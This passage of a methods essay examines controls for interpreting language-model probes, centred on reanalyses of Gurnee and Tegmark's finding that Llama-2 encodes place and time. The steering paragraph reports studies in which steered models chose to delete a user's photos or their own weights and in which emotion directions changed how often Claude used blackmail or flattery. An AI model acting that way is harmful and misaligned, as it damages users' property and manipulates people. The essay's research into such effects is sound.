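Adding features has no natural stopping point. A program that applied the rules of Othello to the list of moves would score 1 and leave no headroom. The floor therefore has to leave out the computation the researcher wants to detect, here the flipping of discs. Deciding what to leave out is easy for a board game but much harder for emotion, where people disagree about what a model would have to compute beyond word associations. Garg recommends declaring the features before looking at the probe's score and reporting a series of floors when no single choice is clearly right.

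Setting the ceiling to 1 makes any positive U too low when the true ceiling is below 1. For example, if the floor is 0.60 and the probe scores 0.70, a ceiling of 1 gives a U of 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. If the full text supports a score of only 0.80, U should be 0.10/0.20 = 0.50. A weak text classifier causes the opposite error, because it sets the floor too low and makes U too high. These errors may not cancel, so U is only approximate for most language-model studies.

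### Testing what the model uses

If a text-only baseline scores as high as the probe, the text was enough to predict the property. The model may still rely on different cues, and it may or may not use the property. For example, Llama-2-Chat might combine many details of wording into an estimate of the user's age and adjust its answers accordingly, or it might ignore age completely, and the probe could score 0.98 in either case. A probe score above the baseline doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds, either.

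Steering is a causal test in which researchers add a direction to a model's vectors while it generates text. Tagliabue and colleagues report that adding the pain direction made models describe themselves as worthless, and that steered models chose actions that deleted a user's photos or the models' own weights. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their emotion directions affected how often Claude used blackmail or flattery. Averaged static embeddings produce no behaviour, so Barenholtz's findings don't count against these steering results.

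Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour without showing what the direction represents. The pain direction also makes words such as "hurt", "shame" and "worthless" more likely. A direction that only promoted these words could produce the same statements about worthlessness, and those statements might then influence the model's later choices. A suitable control would steer the model with a direction that promotes the same words but comes from text unrelated to pain.

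An intervention is more convincing when researchers can predict its exact result. In Othello, changing the colour of one disc changes which moves are legal. Li and colleagues edited the network's representation of individual discs and found that the moves it predicted were mostly legal on the edited board, which vocabulary can't explain.

Behavioural tests can be similarly precise if they change one quantity and keep the wording nearly constant. For example, a user might report taking either two tablets or twenty. The average of the static vectors is almost the same for both messages, so a much more alarmed response to the second would need another explanation. Sofroniew and colleagues used graded scenarios like this. Barenholtz considers such scenarios, together with steering, the most likely source of evidence about the model itself.

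## The claim that language models contain maps, under each control

Researchers have tested the claim that language models contain maps against most of these controls. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) read the coordinates of cities, lakes and buildings from the internal vectors of Llama-2, a family of models trained only on text. Their result holds up easily under the weaker controls but poorly under the strictest ones. Researchers disagree about how much the strict controls matter, because a map built from word statistics might still count as a map.

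### From place names to coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled 39,585 names of places around the world, such as "Los Angeles", "Caspian Sea" and "St. Peter's Basilica". They gave the model one name at a time and recorded the vector from every layer at the name's last token. They trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these vectors on about four fifths of the names, then tested it on the rest.

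The probe was a ridge regression, which chooses its weights W to minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where A has one row per place and Y holds the true coordinates. The second term penalises large weights, which limits overfitting.

They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for three kinds of date. The table gives R² for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models. The last column gives the floor that Garg later computed from the spelling of the names.

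| What the probe predicts | Names | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Location of US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Location of New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Year a historical figure died | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
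| Date of a news headline | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking the model for the coordinates before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered accuracy by more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected. The name was still complete, so this is another example of random text disturbing a model without removing the relevant content.

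Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or more coherent representations of the real world. They concluded that their results favour coherent representations, and that the models have basic ingredients of a world model. They did not claim to have found a full world model that can predict the effects of events.

Most of the comparisons in the next table come from two 2026 reanalyses by Garg and Barenholtz. All the Llama-2 scores are for the 7-billion-parameter model and are R² values unless the row is labeled otherwise.

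| Comparison | Score without the language model | Llama-2 | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling of the name, worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | Knowledge of locations that spelling does not supply |
| Spelling of the name, New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | No evidence of a city map |
| Average of static vectors for the words in the name | 0.47 to 0.59 | 0.88 | A large advantage over word associations |
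| Static vector for the correctly identified place | 0.79 | 0.89 to 0.90 | A smaller lead in R², and much greater precision |
| Average position of places in the true country | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.88 | Nothing in R² that requires more than knowing countries |
| Order of places within a country (correlation) | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.35 for latitude, 0.23 for longitude | A weak ordering inside countries |
| Whole continents left out of probe training | −0.94 to −0.03 | −0.22 for latitude, −0.64 for longitude | No coordinates that a linear probe can extend to a new continent |

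### What the name gives away

The spelling floor of 0.61 is high for a method that starts with no knowledge of geography. Garg counted every sequence of two to four characters in each name and trained ordinary regression models on the counts. These models can learn from the places in their training data that a name ending in "-stan" is probably in Central Asia.

Some of the clues are explicit. About a quarter of the worldwide names included a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark moved that part to the front, giving "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the probe would not read the vector at the word "Iowa". The state's name was still in the text, so both the language model's vectors and the character counts could still reflect it.

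On the world dataset, Llama-2 scores well above the floor set by spelling alone. It recovers 70% of the headroom above that floor with 7 billion parameters and 77% with 70 billion. For New York City, the larger model's score is within the floor's 95% interval (0.29 to 0.37) and the smaller model's is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark had noted that the largest model gained most on this dataset, and suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. But many of the New York names contain a borough or a number, and Garg points out that larger models may instead be better at using these clues.

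The low floor for songs, films and books may come from how the data were split. Each artist's works were all in either the training set or the test set, so clues from some of an artist's titles could not help with the others. Llama-2 recovers at least 75% of the headroom for these works, but the smaller model recovers only 21% for headlines.

### Random weights and untouched input vectors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated the worldwide experiment with its random-weight test, using Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than any Llama-2. Place was one of three probing tasks in the paper, which reports that the test removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced effect sizes. An untrained network is a demanding comparison because, as Garg's floor shows, a decoder can do well with the name alone. But the small model makes this a weak test of the original claim, since accuracy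 rose with model size.

Barenholtz's measurements on Llama-2 itself are more informative about its layers. The average of the model's input vectors for all the tokens of a name, before any layer has processed them, predicts latitude with an R² of 0.53 and longitude with an R² of 0.60. Random layers on top of these vectors could not add geographic knowledge. The trained layers raise both scores to 0.88, so what they learned accounts for a gain of about 0.3.

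Little of that gain seems to come from combining the pieces of a name. The original probe uses only the vector at the last token, and 97% of the names have more than one token in Pythia's tokenizer. But averaging the input vectors of all the tokens in a name closes little of the gap.

### Word associations and identified places

The input vectors of Llama-2 score about the same as averaged static embeddings. Barenholtz tested GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText on the original places and train-test split. All three scored slightly below Garg's spelling floor, so static embeddings are not necessarily harder to beat than spelling. Garg's decoders could be nonlinear and had detailed spelling features, while Barenholtz used a linear probe on 300 numbers per name. The embeddings carry associations from other texts, but averaging blurs them.

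Barenholtz examined those associations by correlating each word's similarity to the place names with the places' coordinates. Words such as "learnt" and "organising" were closer to eastern places, because British spellings are more common there than American ones. The names of two American universities, "Purdue" and "UCLA", were closer to western places. "Dengue" and "Mozambican" were closer to southern ones. Some words had correlations as high as 0.45 with latitude or longitude, although none of them is a coordinate.

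Averaged word vectors also represent place names poorly. "Paris" has the same vector whether the place is in France or Texas, and the vector for "Dallas County" mixes everything written about Dallas with everything written about counties. Much of a language model's lead over averaged word vectors might come from identifying which place a name refers to.

To test this, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. These vectors scored 0.79 on both coordinates, compared with 0.61 and 0.66 for averaged word vectors from the same system. Pythia-2.8B scored 0.77 and 0.81 on the same places. For the year of death, the entity vectors scored 0.80 and Llama-2 scored 0.82, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

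The static vectors have two advantages in this comparison. They are given the correct identity of each place, which Llama-2 has to infer from the name, and they were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. The result shows that fixed associations are enough to produce a high score once the identity is known, but not that Llama-2 gets its score that way.

To measure how much Llama-2's vectors overlap with the static ones, Barenholtz also fitted a linear map that predicts Llama-2's vector for a place from its static word vector, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on the remainder. R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. The subtraction hardly changed the score when the static vectors belonged to the wrong places (a pairing shuffle). Removing random directions with the same amount of variance also made little difference. The probe on Llama-2 therefore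 relies largely on information that the static vectors also contain.

### Why the median error tells a different story

Pythia and the entity vectors have nearly the same R², but the median error of Pythia's predicted locations is 1,192 km, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors.

This is possible because R² depends on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions can outweigh many good ones. Suppose one probe misses five cities by 10, 10, 10, 10 and 40 degrees, and another misses each by 20. The squared errors add up to 2,000 in both cases, so the two probes have the same R², but their median errors are 10 and 20 degrees.

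Barenholtz describes the entity vectors as matching Pythia on coordinates, but they match it only on R². Pythia's median error on these places is smaller, and Llama-2's is smaller still, at 758 km, less than a third of the entity vectors' error. This is the best evidence in the reanalysis that the language models contain more information about where places are than these static vectors do. It doesn't show what form that extra information takes, because a model that identified the right country more often would also have a smaller median error.

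### Why knowing the country is enough for 0.96

Most of the variation in latitude and longitude is between countries, because most countries are small compared with the world. A predictor can therefore score very well by giving every place in a country the same coordinates.

Take Oslo, Tromsø, Cairo and Aswan, at roughly 60, 70, 30 and 24 degrees north. Their mean is 46, and the squared distances from it add up to 1,512. A predictor that knows only the country puts both Norwegian cities at 65 and both Egyptian ones at 27. Its squared errors add up to 68, so

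R² = 1 − 68/1,512 = 0.96

It places Oslo and Tromsø at the same point, although they are more than 1,000 km apart.

On the real data, Barenholtz predicted each test place's coordinates by averaging those of the training places in its true country. The R² happens to be 0.96 again for latitude, and it is 0.97 for longitude. This predictor is given the country, so it is no fairer a competitor than the entity vectors, but it shows that R² alone isn't enough to distinguish a map from a list of countries. The same is true of dates, where a predictor given only the century of someone's death has an R² that rounds to 1.00.

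Gurnee and Tegmark had seen this problem themselves. Llama-2 might have a separate direction for each country that is active only for places in that country. The probe could then compute

latitude = Σ_c (latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0)

The model would represent which country a place is in, and all the geography would come from the probe's training labels.

Barenholtz therefore measured how well each probe orders places within a country. The method subtracts each country's average from both the predictions and the true values, then correlates what is left. A probe that recovers only each place's country would score 0. Llama-2's correlations of 0.35 and 0.23 are well above GloVe's 0.06 and 0.05, but they are low for a model said to contain a map.

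These correlations probably understate what is in Llama-2's vectors. The original probe was trained to minimise error over the whole world, which depends far more on telling countries apart than on ordering the places inside them. When Barenholtz removed everything in the vectors that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53, though the new probe could not place anything on the globe.

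This partly answers the objection that Llama-2 has only country labels, but it doesn't rule out labels for smaller regions, such as states and provinces. Static word vectors can also explain part of the finer ordering. Removing what they share with Llama-2 beyond the country lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39.

### Leaving out countries and continents

If the probe learns the position of each country from its labels, it should fail on a country that was missing from its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing would give about 0.5. For the largest Llama-2, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when countries were left out, which is worse but still much better than guessing.

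They found that the probe tended to put an unseen country in the right direction relative to others but at the wrong absolute position. They called this weak evidence that the model has learned its own spatial coordinates, which the probe must convert into latitude and longitude. They also acknowledged that a hierarchy of regional labels could produce the same result. An unseen country usually has neighbours in the training data that share its region, its climate and often its language. The probe did much worse on boroughs of New York City when they were left out, with an error of 0.43.

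Leaving out a whole continent removes most of those neighbours. Barenholtz did this for five continents, and every representation predicted the locations of the missing places less accurately than guessing their mean location would have. Llama-2's median error was 34 degrees of latitude, or about 3,800 km, with Europe left out, and 153 degrees of longitude with the Americas left out.

The Americas are an unfair test in one respect, because the probe had to predict longitudes far outside the range it was trained on. This is less of a problem for Europe, since the other continents cover nearly the same latitudes. If the model had one set of coordinates for the whole world that a linear probe could read, the probe should have done better on Europe.

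Dates held up slightly better. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods by year of death and left out one period at a time. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for all the static vectors, including those for identified people. The language models' scores are low, but this is one test where they have something the static vectors lack. On random splits, the entity vectors had matched Llama-2 on the same kind of date.

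### Confound or source

Suppose that word statistics did explain the whole score. Researchers would still disagree about whether that counts against a map.

On one view, word statistics are a rival explanation to a map inside the model. Gurnee and Tegmark frame the question this way, contrasting superficial statistics with representations of the real world. Barenholtz accepts the contrast and uses static embeddings to represent the statistical side, but concludes only that accurate decoding and success on new names do not by themselves establish a world model.

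On the other view, models learn the structure of the world from word statistics, because people write about neighbouring cities together. If so, finding a rough map in a static embedding shows that the map is easy to learn from text, and is not evidence against its being a map.

This second view has an older history in psychology. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in "Language encodes geographical information" that latent semantic analysis, an early method for building word vectors from co-occurrence, could recover the relative locations of cities. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later made a similar argument about Middle-earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. The text preserves the geography Tolkien had in mind, but Middle-earth doesn't exist, which makes it harder to infer contact with the world from a recovered map.

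Gurnee and Tegmark knew of this work but considered it limited because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They raised a similar objection to a 2021 study that found BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 no better than Word2Vec at predicting city coordinates, because the three language models were small. The objection was reasonable, but they did not test static embeddings on their own much larger dataset, and Barenholtz's results show that the correlations there are not weak.

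Philosophers also debate whether text alone can connect a model to the world. The debate goes back to Stevan Harnad's thought experiment of trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every word leads only to other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models escape this problem, without needing images or a body, because they stand in the right causal and historical relations to the things their words are about. But this argument applies particularly to models fine-tuned on human feedback, and Gurnee and Tegmark used the base versions of Llama-2, which had no such training.

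### How word statistics can produce a map

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the claim that geographic information in a model comes from word statistics. It derives the shape that word vectors should take if words for nearby places or times tend to occur together.

They start from an earlier result about static embeddings. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j the probabilities of each word. Models like Word2Vec in effect compress the table

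M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)] ≈ log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)]

The expression on the right is the pointwise mutual information, which also appears in the argument for the Platonic hypothesis. The model fits vectors whose inner products approximate the table's entries.

The main assumption is that for words about places, an entry depends only on the distance between the places:

M_ij = C(distance between i and j)

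Three cities show what follows. Lisbon, Madrid and Barcelona lie roughly in a line from west to east, at nearly equal intervals. Suppose the table has these made-up values:

| | Lisbon | Madrid | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Madrid | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Barcelona | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the average vector subtracted, the vectors that reproduce this table are (−1, 0.33) for Lisbon, (0, −0.67) for Madrid and (1, 0.33) for Barcelona. The first number places the cities from west to east with the correct spacing, although the table contains no coordinates. The second number varies less and makes the line of cities curve in the space of vectors.

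With many evenly spaced items, the same calculation produces waves. If C falls off exponentially, as exp(−distance/σ), the vector for an item at position x is, up to scaling,

[a₁ sin(k₁x), a₂ cos(k₂x), a₃ sin(k₃x), …]

with

aₙ = √[2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)]

Here kₙ is the frequency of the n-th wave. The amplitude aₙ shrinks as the frequency grows, so the largest components of the vector vary slowly with position. The slowest wave rises from one end of the line to the other, so it can serve as a rough coordinate. Faster waves add finer detail. For months of the year, which form a closed loop, the two slowest waves together make a circle.

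A linear probe can add these waves together to reconstruct the position. Karkada and colleagues prove, for an idealised grid that wraps around at its edges, that the squared error left after using the r largest components shrinks as

r^(−1/D)

where D is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map. On a map, halving the squared error therefore takes about four times as many components.

Real places aren't evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues solved the model numerically for the 48 contiguous US states. They assumed that how often two states occur together depends only on the distance between their centres. The main components varied slowly across the country, and so did those of word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, text-embedding models and a large language model. The agreement was good but qualitative. The theory applies to word embeddings and doesn't yet explain how a language model uses context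 to refine a vector, such as when "May" could be a month or a verb.

### Deleting the direct evidence

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months comes only from sentences that mention two months. They removed every month–month entry from the co-occurrence table and recomputed the vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months, excluding the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the correct order.

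The reason is that many other words vary with the seasons. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In their model, each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is highest at zero and falls off on either side. Averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two words depend only on the gap between their favourite times. Thousands of words carry this pattern, so removing the 144 month–month entries hardly affects it. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

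This works like a negative control on the training data, and it shows that direct co-occurrence is not necessary. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the same is true for geography, and Barenholtz's list of words, from "dengue" to "organising", is consistent with this. Neither result depends on a neural network that processes sentences, so a sceptic can accept both.

The assumption about distance is less natural for places than for months. A border can change the language, currency and government within a few kilometres, so two towns on opposite sides may share fewer words than two distant towns in the same country. Countries account for a large share of Llama-2's score, which suggests that borders matter. But the theory also predicts a smooth, blurred map, with a clear broad layout and weak local detail. A list of countries and a blurred map would therefore both be likely to give poor ordering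 within countries.

A probe's failure on an unseen continent doesn't rule out such a map either. The waves add up to a straight line only over the range on which the probe was trained. Outside that range, the same combination of waves can take almost any value, even if the underlying arrangement of places is perfectly regular.

### What each side would count as a map

Barenholtz asks for cases in which a prompt's wording is associated with a different place from the location it describes. A prompt might describe an invented town with a Russian name in southern Brazil. If the probe places the town's vector near Moscow, it is picking up associations of the name. If it places the vector in Brazil, the model has used the description, although researchers would have to rule out words such as "Brazil" in the prompt as a simpler cue. Barenholtz would also count success on whole continents or periods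 missing from the probe's training, and effects on the model's behaviour, as evidence.

People who see word statistics as the source of the representation already count its shape as evidence of a map, provided that the shape follows from how places are arranged and not from how the researcher trained a probe. Karkada and colleagues find the shape without using coordinates as training labels, so their result avoids the objection that the probe supplied the geography. Places near borders could help test their account against the possibility that the model only represents which country each place is in. On a smooth map, two towns a few kilometres apart should have similar vectors even if a border separates them, whereas country labels would put each town near the centre of its own country.

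Both sides agree that it matters whether the model uses the arrangement. Gurnee and Tegmark offer some evidence that it does for time. They found a neuron in Llama-2 whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They then gave the model sentences about well-known works, each sentence ending in "was written in 19", and set the neuron to different values. This changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They compared the effect with that of nine other neurons in the same layer.

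This is better evidence of use than any probe score, but it concerns one neuron and one kind of sentence. The neuron could directly make certain digits more likely without being part of a timeline that the model uses elsewhere. An equivalent test for maps would shift a city's vector north and ask the model several different questions about the city. If the model then gave a colder January, longer summer days and different neighbouring towns, all consistent with the same new location, a list of word associations would be a much less plausible explanation.

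## Choosing and combining controls

The probe that reads places from Llama-2 looks strong compared with a control that uses the spelling of the names, but weak compared with one that uses a list of countries. Researchers who pick a control after seeing such numbers can often find one that gives the answer they prefer, so they have to choose it beforehand, based on exactly what they want to claim.

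### From a claim to a control

*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* uses three legitimate comparisons involving coffee to show that the choice of control determines which effect an experiment measures. Comparing coffee with decaffeinated coffee isolates the effect of caffeine on blood pressure. If the control group drinks water instead, the difference also includes the effects of everything else in coffee. If the control group drinks nothing, the difference includes the effect of the fluid as well.

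Comparing a caption with its scrambled version roughly isolates the effect of word order, while comparing it with random tokens also includes the effects of vocabulary and topic.

For the captions and images discussed earlier, the procedure might go like this:

1. Write down the claim, including the score. "Captions align with images because of what they describe, measured by mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10."
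2. Name the rival explanation and the direction in which it would push the score. Cluttered images tend to get long captions, which would raise it.
3. Choose the control that removes only what the claim depends on. Here that means replacing each caption with a fluent, unrelated passage of the same length.
4. Decide which result would count against the claim, and only then compute the scores. If no possible result would count against it, the control is useless as evidence.

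Bots and colleagues also advise epidemiologists to state the source and direction of a suspected bias in advance. The direction matters because a control can separate two explanations only if they predict different results. A full scramble can't separate loss of meaning from unfamiliar wording because both predict the same result.

Researchers can check some rival explanations before they run a model. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) studied models that answer questions about videos and trained probes to tell whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed for an answer. Their program first computes how well properties such as timing predict the labels, and it does not build the dataset if an AUC is too far from 0.5 in either direction. An AUC of 0.428 leaks as much about the labels as 0.572, because a probe can reverse the prediction.

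The table gives the least demanding control that tests each of the four claims. A paper that makes one of the later claims also needs the controls for the earlier ones.

| Claim | Rival explanation | Least demanding control | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is above chance | Luck, or the size of the networks | Pairing shuffle that keeps dependent samples together and repeats the choice of layers | Any real shared property, such as length |
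| It depends on meaning | Length and word frequency | Unrelated passage with matched length and word frequencies | Topic or single words |
| It depends on training | Architecture and word identity | Random-weight models | Learned word associations |
| The model represents the world | Word associations | Static embeddings | Information that the model never uses |

### The two-by-two design

Researchers can measure what training adds by comparing a trained model with a random-weight model, and what word order adds by comparing results on original and scrambled text. To find out whether the gain from training depends on word order, they have to run both models on both versions of the text.

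| | Intact text | Scrambled text | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Random-weight model | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gain from training | 0.18 | 0.08 | **0.10** |

The difference of differences is

(0.30 − 0.18) − (0.12 − 0.10) = 0.10

Training raises the score on intact text by 0.18. Of that gain, 0.10 is present only when the words are in order, and the other 0.08 remains after scrambling. It takes all four scores to show this, because the gain on intact text could come entirely from better vectors for single words, and an untrained network might lose just as much as the trained model's 0.12 when words change position.

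This doesn't show that the 0.10 comes from meaning. Unfamiliarity could produce the same pattern, because only the trained model has a normal state that strange text can disturb. Adding a model trained on shuffled text would help. So would giving both models paraphrases, which Wu and Khosla used as a positive control.

The result also depends on how far each model's score can fall. If unrelated systems score 0.10, the random-weight model started only 0.02 above chance, and scrambling removed all of that. Even if scrambling lowered both models' scores by the same 40%, the difference of differences would be about 0.07. A paper should therefore report all four scores.

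Researchers often test the two drops separately instead of testing the difference between them. Suppose each score in the table has a standard error of 0.03 and the errors are independent. The trained model's drop is then significant (p = 0.005) and the random-weight model's is not (p = 0.64). These two results don't establish that scrambling affects the trained model more, because the difference between the drops has a standard error of 0.06, which gives p = 0.10.

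*Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* gives a starker example, in which p is 0.009 in one group and 0.011 in another. At a threshold of 0.01, only the first is significant, although the evidence in the two groups is almost the same. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies of whether a treatment affects the sexes differently, and found that only 29% of the analyses tested the difference directly.

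Ben-Ami and colleagues used a two-by-two design on real data. They took two questions about the same video and two clips from it, each containing the evidence for just one of the questions. If s(W, q) is the probe's estimated probability that clip W contains the evidence for question q, then

DiD = [s(W₁, q₁) − s(W₁, q₂)] − [s(W₂, q₁) − s(W₂, q₂)]

Any general tendency to score one question or one clip higher cancels out, so a probe that ignores the question gets 0. The average over 1,208 such sets was 0.43 out of a possible 2 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.48). This is good evidence that the probe responds to the combination of clip and question, though the probe is far from reliable. Changing only the question reversed its ranking on 66% of the pairs.

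### Controls that cannot fail

Ben-Ami and colleagues also trained probes on layer 0, the vectors that enter the network before any processing. At the last token of the prompt, the AUC was exactly 0.500 in all seven models, compared with 0.733 to 0.905 at the models' best layers. The layer 0 AUC had to be 0.500 because, for a given question, the last token is the same whichever clip comes before it, so its input vector can't contain anything about the clip.

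Ben-Ami and colleagues point this out in an appendix and warn against offering such a value as evidence on its own. In the main text, they still use it to argue that the signal appears only after the network combines picture and question. The input vectors for the video frames are a better baseline because they do differ between clips. They gave AUCs of 0.579 to 0.683, so the later layers still score clearly higher.

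However, a score that should have a known value can expose a flaw in the set-up. In another of their datasets, every clip appeared twice, once with each label, so a probe that saw only the frames should have scored 0.500, but it scored 0.069. One copy had ended up in the training set and the other in the test set, so the probe could learn the label of the first and apply it to the second, where it was wrong. Keeping both copies in the same set brought the score to 0.500.

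### Controls that do harm of their own

A mismatched item can mislead a model as well as deprive it of information. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how concrete 2,082 words are, from 1 to 5. The models saw each word with no image, an image retrieved for that word, or an image retrieved for a different word. The table gives the root mean square error against people's ratings for one model, Gemma 3.

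| Words | No image | Matching image | Mismatched image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.745 | 0.787 | 1.511 |
| Abstract | 0.730 | 0.951 | 0.617 |
| Concrete | 0.758 | 0.616 | 1.973 |

Matching images nearly halve the error compared with mismatched images but slightly increase it compared with no image, so the first comparison alone is misleading. For concrete words, matching images reduce the error by 1.36 compared with mismatched images, but by only 0.14 compared with no image. For abstract words, mismatched images gave a lower error than no image, so even within one model, mismatched images don't always do harm.

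The same problem can arise when a researcher replaces a relevant passage in a prompt with an unrelated one. The drop in accuracy then reflects both the loss of useful information and any distraction from the new passage. A third condition with neutral filler helps separate the two effects.

### Differences in length and format

Choosing a neutral condition is difficult because two plausible choices can lead to opposite conclusions. For abstract words, the error of another model, Pixtral, was 1.560 with no image and 0.696 with a blank white one, although the blank image contains no information about any word. With matching images from ImageNet, the error was 1.303. The matching images therefore reduced the error by 0.26 compared with no image but increased it by 0.61 compared with a blank one.

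If a claim is about what the images show, a blank image is a closer control than no image because it keeps the format of the prompt. The equivalent for text is filler of the same length, which keeps the number of tokens and their positions the same, whereas deleting the text changes both.

Differences in timing can be just as misleading. When Ben-Ami and colleagues took all their negative examples from before the evidence appeared, a predictor that used only elapsed time reached an AUC of 0.950, higher than the probe's 0.919. Taking negative examples from both before and after the evidence lowered the timing predictor's AUC to 0.527 but the probe's only to 0.874. The second comparison is much better evidence for the probe, even though the probe scores lower.

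### Too few repetitions

With K random permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1). Ben-Ami and colleagues reached this limit when they added their "evidence is present" direction to a model's vectors. The model then answered more often instead of saying that it hadn't seen enough. The effect was larger than for any of the 35 alternative directions, which gives p = 1/36, or 0.028.

An effect ten times as large would have given the same p-value. Correcting for two tests would lower the threshold to 0.025, which no result could reach with 35 alternatives. The size of the effect is more persuasive here, because the direction turned 101 refusals into answers, while a control direction of equal strength turned only three.

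Some software leaves the extra 1 out of the formula, which hides the limit. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), this omission understates most published permutation p-values by about 1/K and can produce a p-value of exactly zero, which passes any correction for multiple tests. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the extra 1 is exact if the permutations are effectively different from one another and from the true order.

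For m tests with a Bonferroni correction at level α, the researcher needs at least

K = m/α − 1

permutations. For 432 tests at the 0.05 level, that is 8,639. Shuffles of stored vectors are cheap enough for this, but thousands of newly trained models are not, so a study that relies on retraining has to limit its number of tests.

### Nine controls on brain recordings

No single control rules out every rival explanation. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, a preprint from June 2026, used nine families of controls to test whether eight small language models predict brain activity during films, a podcast and spoken stories.

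| Control | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| Simple features such as word timing | The language model adds nothing to them |
| Random features, equally many | A regression with many inputs can fit almost anything |
| Random features that change equally slowly | Both signals drift over time |
| Circular shift | Slow trends create a match at any alignment |
| Context reset at each sentence | A long context helps, whatever the current words are |
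| Reversed context | Any context helps, in any direction |
| Shuffled layer labels | A difference between layers is an indexing error |
| Shuffled tokens | The words matter and their order does not |
| Shuffled blocks within a story | The general content of the story is enough |

The study compared each language-model result with the strongest control available for it. Each dataset had 144 summary results, one for every combination of eight models, three layers and six linguistic quantities, such as how surprising a word is. Of the 432 results across the three datasets, 67 passed.

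| Dataset | People in the comparison | Results that passed | Average lead over the best control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain Treebank (films, electrodes) | 10 | 38 of 144 | −0.067 |
| Podcast ECoG (podcast, electrodes) | 8 | 29 of 144 | −0.044 |
| MEG-MASC (stories, magnetoencephalography) | 11 | 0 of 144 | −0.063 |

The 67 results are weak evidence for the language models. In a typical passing result from the podcast data, only one of the eight people had a positive average. Also, 18 of the 67 came from the embedding layer, where the model has not yet processed any context.

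The negative averages are also weaker evidence against the models than they look. A model exactly as good as each of its nine controls would still score lower, on average, than the best of them, because the scores are noisy. If the model and its controls were interchangeable, the model would score highest one time in ten, or in about 43 of 432 results. The models scored highest in 67, but many of the results share the same recordings, and the available controls varied between results.

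Comparing the models with one family at a time avoids this bias. On average, the models had no lead over four of the five families for which the study reports this comparison, and they led the fifth, circular shifts, by only 0.002. Another safeguard would be to treat each control in turn as if it were the model and compare it with the best of the others. This would show how often a control passes the same test.

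Prediction was also weak on average, which left little for the controls to explain. About 49% of scores were positive (5,541 of 11,232), roughly what noise would produce, although the study describes positive scores as widespread. Averaged over people, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was at most 0.006, and every interval included zero.

This could mean that the models match the brain poorly or that the analysis misses weak signals. The positive controls leave both possibilities open. The analysis easily recovered a strong artificial signal added to simulated recordings, but the study doesn't establish how that signal compares in strength with a real brain response. In Brain Treebank, a check for responses to the start of each word passed in only 5 of 30 cases in the first tenth of a second.

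A separate test compared the pattern of prediction scores across electrodes or sensors with the pattern derived from the brain data. In Brain Treebank, the average similarity was 0.10 for the models and 0.38 for the best control. The study ran each of these controls only once, so it has no null distribution to show how much a control's score varies by chance.

### What to report

A paper should give the raw score, the name of the measure and the rule for choosing layers, which You and colleagues also applied to their shuffled scores. A calibrated score of the kind Gröger and colleagues propose is useful alongside the raw score but shouldn't replace it, because readers can't recover the chance level from the calibrated score.

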